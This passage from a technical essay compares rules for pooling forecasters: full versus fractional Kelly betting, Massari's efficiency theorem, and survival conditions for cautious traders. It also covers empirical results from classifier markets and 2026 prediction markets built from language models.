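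Critch and Russell suggest making the bets in a contract explicit, which might also make it more attractive to both sides. A designer can require members to avoid complete certainty. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of each move going astray, the first slip would have cut their relative influence by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. The designer could also guarantee every member a minimum level of influence or a minimum share of the results. By their own estimates, members would expect less under such guarantees. If Alice and Bob each insist on at least half the cake, each gets a certain 20 instead of an expected 27.

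## Deciding whether exact Bayesian updating is worth keeping

A group can pass the coherence, mixture and merging tests and still forecast worse than a group that fails them. A group that passes the mixture test treats its members as rival hypotheses, one of which is right. How well this approach forecasts depends on what the members are like.

If one member's probabilities are correct, it is hard to do better than full Kelly betting. Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study traders with fixed beliefs who bet on independent repeats of one event. They prove that if all of them make full Kelly bets, the trader with the lowest expected log loss ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to that trader's belief. If that belief is correct, the earlier bound limits the log loss the group incurs from having to find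 it.

When no member is right, the same convergence makes the market's price less accurate. If the true chance of heads is 35%, Ada and Ben's market moves from the correct price of 35% to Ada's 60%.

This can also happen to good forecasters. Suppose two programs bet on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each gets a separate clue to each question. Each clue favours the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other, and each program gives 80% probability to the answer its clue favours. Wealth changes hands only when the programs disagree, and each is then equally likely to win, so their wealth ratio drifts at random. After 100 questions, one program holds more than 99% of the wealth about half the time, although both forecast equally well.

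| Forecast | Average log loss per question |
|---|---|
| One program alone | 0.500 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.429 |
| Both clues combined by Bayes' rule | 0.374 |

Full Kelly betting starts this group in the second row and pushes it towards the first.

### Massari's efficiency theorem

Massari asks how much a forecaster gains or loses by leaving Bayes' rule. He compares the Bayesian mixture with forecasts from the economies described earlier, in which traders consume and save and γ measures their caution. Both use the same beliefs. Let B be the probability that the mixture gives to everything observed so far, and Q the probability that the economy's forecasts give to it. Then

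D = ln B − ln Q

is the extra log loss from using the economy's forecasts. At γ = 1 they are the Bayesian forecasts. Otherwise:

- If one trader's beliefs are correct, D stays within fixed limits with probability one, whatever the value of γ.
- If γ is above 1, D stays below a fixed limit on every sequence, and for some true processes it falls without limit.
- If γ is below 1, D stays above a fixed limit on every sequence, and for some true processes it rises without limit.

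The theorem assumes finitely many traders and forecasts that rescale the prices one period at a time. Massari proves that D stays bounded for every γ if forecasts instead rescale the prices of whole sequences. A forecaster who knows which round is last can therefore do worse by using that knowledge.

The gain comes from the rescaling. D is the sum of ln r over all rounds, plus a bounded term, where r is the price of a guaranteed unit in the next period divided by the traders' common discount factor. When traders with γ above 1 disagree, r is below 1, so each round of disagreement lowers D. If γ is below 1, disagreement puts r above 1 and raises D. Once one trader has nearly all the wealth, r is close to 1 and D hardly changes.

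### An alternating sequence

Massari's example has two members with equal starting shares. One always assigns probability 1/3 to outcome a, and the other always assigns it 2/3. The outcomes alternate, starting with a. Before each odd round, the members have equally good records, so every rule gives both outcomes 1/2. Before each even round, a has just occurred, so every rule except the constant forecast gives a more than 1/2, and then b occurs.

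| Rule | Probability given to the actual outcome, odd rounds | Even rounds | Log loss over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ approaching 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 89.6 |
| Bayes (γ = 1) | 1/2 | 4/9 | 75.2 |
| γ = 2 | 1/2 | 8/17 | 72.3 |
| Constant forecast of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 69.3 |

For the Bayesian, the member who favours a has 2/3 of the weight after the first round. The forecast for a is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, which leaves 4/9 for b. At γ = 2, that member's share is only 0.586. The power average gives 0.515 for a and 0.458 for b, and dividing each by their sum of 0.972 gives forecasts of 9/17 and 8/17.

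In the ratio that compares γ = 2 with Bayes, Massari's manuscript prints 9/17, the probability of the outcome that doesn't occur. The correct value is 8/17, which is still more than the 4/9 from Bayes, so γ = 2 still does better. Its advantage grows by a factor of 18/17 with each pair of rounds, and after 100 rounds it has given the sequence 17 times the probability that Bayes did. The rule with γ near 0, which always follows the current leader, has given the sequence about 1.8 million times less probability than Bayes.

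In practice, D will rarely fall without limit. If the members hold fixed beliefs about independent flips, it does so only when two of them are exactly tied for closest to the truth. For Ada and Ben, that requires a true chance of 31.2%. At any other value, the member closer to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, though more slowly than under Bayes' rule, and the gain stops.

Even with a tie, the gain can be small. Suppose the members at 1/3 and 2/3 forecast a fair coin. Their relative wealth wanders, and D falls noticeably only while their shares are close. Over 10,000 flips, the Bayesian mixture loses about 560 nats on average compared with a constant forecast of 50%, and the rule with γ = 2 recovers only about 26 of them.

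### Adding hypotheses instead

A Bayesian can reply that the problem is the list of hypotheses. If neither 1/3 nor 2/3 is right, the group should include a member at 1/2. Massari accepts that this would work, but he wants to compare ways of using the same information, and a longer list contains different information about what might be true. He adds that filling in the gaps between models is often difficult, and that learning is slower with a larger set of models.

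His answer is fair as a point about learning rules, but a builder can usually add members. If a third member that always assigns probability 1/2 joins the alternating example and all three start with equal wealth, the group's log loss over 100 rounds is 70.4, compared with 72.3 for γ = 2. If one of the original members is right, adding the third raises the group's log loss by at most 0.41 nats, because each original member starts with a third of the wealth instead of half.

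The new member can simply be an account that always bets the equal average of two existing programs, and a few more accounts can hold other fixed averages. This is practical with two or three programs, but with fifty there are too many possible averages to list, and Massari's objection is stronger. He also cites Timmermann (2006), which reports that when every model is wrong, combinations often forecast better if their weights change more slowly than they would under Bayes' rule.

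### Betting pools where several members survive

Caution has a stronger effect in a betting pool than in Massari's economy. In his economy, a trader's share depends on its own record, and the best trader still ends up with everything. In a pool, a cautious member's stakes also lean towards the current price. When one member holds most of the wealth, the others' stakes differ from that member's belief only by a small correction. If the correction moves their stakes towards the truth, they win wealth back.

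Kets and colleagues simulated this with two traders who assigned probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to an event whose true probability was 0.6. They varied the fraction of the Kelly amount that both traders bet, from 0.01 to 1. Each market ran for 100,000 rounds, and they averaged wealth and prices over the last 10,000 rounds and then over 1,000 runs. When both traders bet the full Kelly amount, the one who assigned 0.8 ended up with all the wealth, and the price went to 0.8. When they bet 0.01 of it, both kept some of the wealth, and the average price matched the true probability of 0.6.

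Adding a third trader with a belief of 0.5 didn't change the pattern. Traders with constant relative risk aversion behaved similarly, and setting γ = 20 gave nearly the same results as betting a hundredth of the Kelly stake. Kets and colleagues conjectured that the average price approaches the truth as the bets shrink to zero, provided that the truth lies between the lowest and highest beliefs. If all the traders err on the same side, the one closest to the truth wins, and smaller bets don't make the average price more accurate.

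In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) derive the survival condition for two fractional Kelly traders. When the price has reached one trader's belief, the other trader can recover if its blend of belief and price has a lower expected log loss than the first trader's belief. Both survive if each can recover this way. The table applies the condition to Ada and Ben.

| Fraction of the Kelly amount | True chances of heads at which both survive |
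|---|---|
| Full | 31.2% only |
| One half | 20.6% to 47.4% |
| One fifth | 14.5% to 55.0% |
| One hundredth | 10.2% to 59.8% |

Suppose both agents bet half Kelly and the true chance of heads is 35%. When one agent has nearly all the wealth, the other's blend of belief and price matches the true chance almost exactly, and this is when the blend is most needed. If Ada has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.6 and Ben bets as if heads had about a 35% chance. If Ben has nearly all of it, Ada bets as if heads had that same chance.

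### Why the price can beat every survivor

The earlier bound on log loss shows how survival improves the forecast. Let x be a member's probability for the actual outcome divided by the price. A member that bets a fraction λ of the Kelly amount has its share multiplied by λx + 1 − λ. The logarithm of this factor is λ ln x plus a gap, which is zero if the member agrees with the price and positive if it doesn't. Summing over the run gives

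L = Lᵢ + (1/λ) × [ln(final share ÷ starting share) − sum of the gaps].

L is the log loss of the prices and Lᵢ is the log loss of the member's own beliefs. The first term in the brackets can't exceed ln(1/wᵢ), but the sum of the gaps keeps growing while the price stays away from the member's belief. If several members with different beliefs survive, the price keeps moving between their beliefs, and its total log loss eventually falls below every member's by a margin that grows without limit. At full Kelly the gaps are all zero, so the prices don't improve in this way.

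Caution is a disadvantage when one member is right. The table below compares this disadvantage with the benefit of caution for Ada and Ben. The figures for small bets in the middle column are approximations that hold while the price fluctuates near the truth.

| Fraction of the Kelly amount | True chance 35%: long-run extra log loss per flip | True chance 60%: largest possible extra log loss in total |
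|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.127 | 0.69 |
| One tenth | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| One hundredth | 0.0007 | 69 |

Moving from full Kelly to a tenth risks a one-time loss of about 6 nats, but saves 0.12 nats a flip if the truth lies halfway, so the total saving equals that loss after about 50 flips. A hundredth of Kelly is harder to justify because it saves only another 0.006 nats a flip, and the price takes about 250 flips to close half of any error, compared with 25 at a tenth.

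On the fair coin, a pool whose members put the probability of heads at 1/3 and 2/3 would lose just under 30 nats over 10,000 flips if they bet a tenth of the Kelly amount, while the Bayesian mixture loses about 560.

### How close the price gets to the truth

Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the simulation with traders betting a hundredth of the Kelly amount, using a million independent runs for each of nine true probabilities. For most of the nine, the average price differed from the true probability by a small but statistically significant amount, towards the belief of the trader with the lower expected log loss. They argue that Kets and colleagues missed this bias because successive prices are strongly correlated, which made the earlier study's confidence intervals too wide.

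The bias shrinks as the bets get smaller, but not as the market runs longer. Bottazzi and Giachini (2017), in *Wealth and price distribution by diffusive approximation in a repeated prediction market*, confirm the conjecture about the limit of small bets. They replace the round-by-round market with a continuous-time approximation that becomes exact as the bets shrink to zero, and show that in this limit the price settles on the true probability.

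People are unlikely to bet as little as a hundredth of Kelly. By the 2016 paper's estimate, that fraction corresponds to a γ between 75 and 120, but in an experiment the paper cites, at most 6% of participants had a γ above 1.37. At half or quarter Kelly, which the paper treats as realistic, the bias is much larger. This objection applies only to markets of human traders, since a designer who sets λ in code can choose any value.

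The average price can even be further from the true probability than one trader's belief is. With a true probability of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and bets of 96% of the Kelly amount, the average price is 0.319, so the belief of 0.1 is closer in percentage points. But the belief of 0.32 has a lower expected log loss than the belief of 0.1, and Bottazzi and Giachini prove that when both traders survive, the average price always has a lower expected log loss than either belief.

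In another test, one trader gives up its own view and adopts the last price as its belief. The price then moves steadily towards the other trader's belief, even if the imitator started with the correct one. Deferring to the price improves it only if traders keep some weight on their own opinions.

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) extends these results to traders who consume and save. Each trader mixes a fixed personal view with a market consensus weighted by traders' consumption. With logarithmic utility and constant total consumption, this is fractional Kelly betting. In the paper's main example, the true probability is 0.5, the personal views are 0.4 and 0.7, and each trader gives its own view a weight of 20%. If the consensus were at 0.4, the second trader would believe 0.46 and gain wealth. If it were at 0.7, the first would believe 0.64 and gain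 wealth. Neither trader ends up with all the wealth, and the consensus has a lower average log loss than either personal view.

In this two-trader example, the more accurate trader has to defer too. If it bets on its own view alone, it survives, but the consensus is only as accurate as that view. The other trader loses everything unless it gives its own view a weight below two thirds. As the weights on personal views shrink towards zero, the consensus approaches the truth, as long as some mixture of those views equals the truth.

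All these studies assume that the event has the same probability in every round and that members never learn from the outcomes. A member using the rule of succession would learn the probability on its own, and there would be no reason to keep inaccurate members. The results apply best to members with biases that training can't remove.

### Classifiers in 2012

Storkey and colleagues tested cautious members on seven standard sets of real data, with tasks such as recognising letters and diagnosing breast cancer. They repeated each test 30 times, each time randomly splitting the data into two thirds for training and one third for testing. In the main comparison the members were 20 decision trees from a random forest, a method that normally averages its trees with equal weights. Each member's γ was 1 plus a random amount averaging 3.

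The cautious market had a lower log loss than the ordinary random forest on all seven datasets. The average difference over a test set ranged from 1.1 nats on the smallest dataset to 190 on letter recognition. The cautious market also beat a market of members with logarithmic utility, with p-values below 0.01 on every dataset. Drawing γ at random worked about as well as choosing the best single value in hindsight on the one dataset where the two were compared.

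These tests are weak evidence against Bayesian updating because every experiment used the batch method described earlier, which departs from Bayes' rule. The trees were also about equally good, so there was little to gain from shifting wealth toward the better ones. The experiments do support the cautious members' power average. On letter recognition, changing γ improved the forecasts more than adjusting the wealth did.

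Storkey and colleagues suggested that members might learn which situations make them money and bet more in those. Later designs took up related ideas. In one, described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), a member's purchases depend on whether a case falls inside a certain region of the data.

### Language models in 2026

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran a betting market among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that is small by current standards. Each copy started with $100 and bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Wealth carried over across the 50 questions of each trial, so accurate copies could gain influence. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time (±5.2 points), while a single copy working alone scored 70.2%. Markets of 5 to 40 copies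 did no better.

The copies tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.70 between two copies' errors. A group of N members whose errors have correlation ρ is about as informative as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For ten copies that is 1.4, and adding more copies can never raise it above 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4.

The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten members are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

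The copies in this market traded with an automated market maker, and each staked a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. At a price of 0.5 that is half the Kelly amount, so the market was not a full-Kelly pool. The scores also count only right answers, regardless of the confidence implied by the prices. But the main lesson doesn't depend on the betting rule. Shifting wealth between members can change the group's forecast only where the members differ, and these copies hardly differed.

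Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, address a different weakness. A wealth share is one number for all questions, so it can't show that one model is better at medicine and another at science. In their system each model submits a forecast and a wager for every question, and the wagers serve as the weights in the average. A model's net payout is

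wager × (its score − a baseline from the other models − c × wager),

where c is a positive constant. If the model expects to beat the baseline by A, its best wager is A/(2c). A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. The baseline doesn't depend on the model's own report, so exaggerating a forecast can't improve the payout.

Each model learned to use its own internal activity to decide how much to wager. On four sets of exam-style and medical questions and one forecasting benchmark, the system predicted about as well as methods that train the weights centrally with access to every model's internals. Unlike those methods, it lets the models' owners keep those internals private. The operator may have to subsidise the payouts, up to a limit it chooses.

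Luo and colleagues also prove that if models report honestly and reinvest their winnings, a simpler version of the system reproduces Bayesian model averaging. Neither of these 2026 studies compares exact Bayesian wealth with fractional Kelly betting on the same forecasts, so the case for caution still rests mainly on theory and simulated coin flips.

### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on why the members disagree. The last column gives evidence that a designer can look for in the records.

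| Situation | Rule to start with | Evidence that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One member is probably right throughout, or the group needs a tight guarantee against its best member | Full Kelly betting | A fixed average of the members keeps beating the price |
| Members have lasting errors in opposite directions | Full Kelly with extra accounts for averages, or about a tenth of Kelly if there are too many averages to list | One member keeps beating the price, or the outcomes lie outside the range of beliefs |
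| The best member changes over time | Fixed share | The same member leads throughout |
| Members hold separate evidence | Exchange likelihood ratios, or correct the average afterwards | The combined forecasts are too extreme |
| Members are good at different questions | A separate weight or wager for each question | One set of weights predicts new questions as well |
| Members are copies of one model | Replace some with different models | Errors remain highly correlated |

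The fourth row applies to the two programs with separate clues. When the equally weighted average of their forecasts is 80%, the favoured answer is right 94% of the time. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a general proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging different, well-calibrated forecasts gives a forecast that is too cautious. It also cites a formula for correcting this. The designer can apply such a correction to the published forecast without changing the accounts.

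Fractional Kelly betting also fails the order check and the merging test. If a group sells claims that span several rounds, or lets members open and close accounts freely, it therefore has a reason to keep full Kelly betting and add members rather than switch to fractional betting.

If the members' forecasts don't depend on the price, the designer can replay the record under each rule and compare the log losses. Log loss suits a group whose forecasts inform bets of varying size. If the group acts only when the price passes 90%, the designer should instead compare the harm each rule's mistakes at that threshold would have done.

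A designer who can't choose a rule in advance can run several on simulated accounts and make each rule's forecast a member of an outer full-Kelly pool. With four rules and equal starting wealth, the outer pool's total log loss can't exceed that of the best rule by more than ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.
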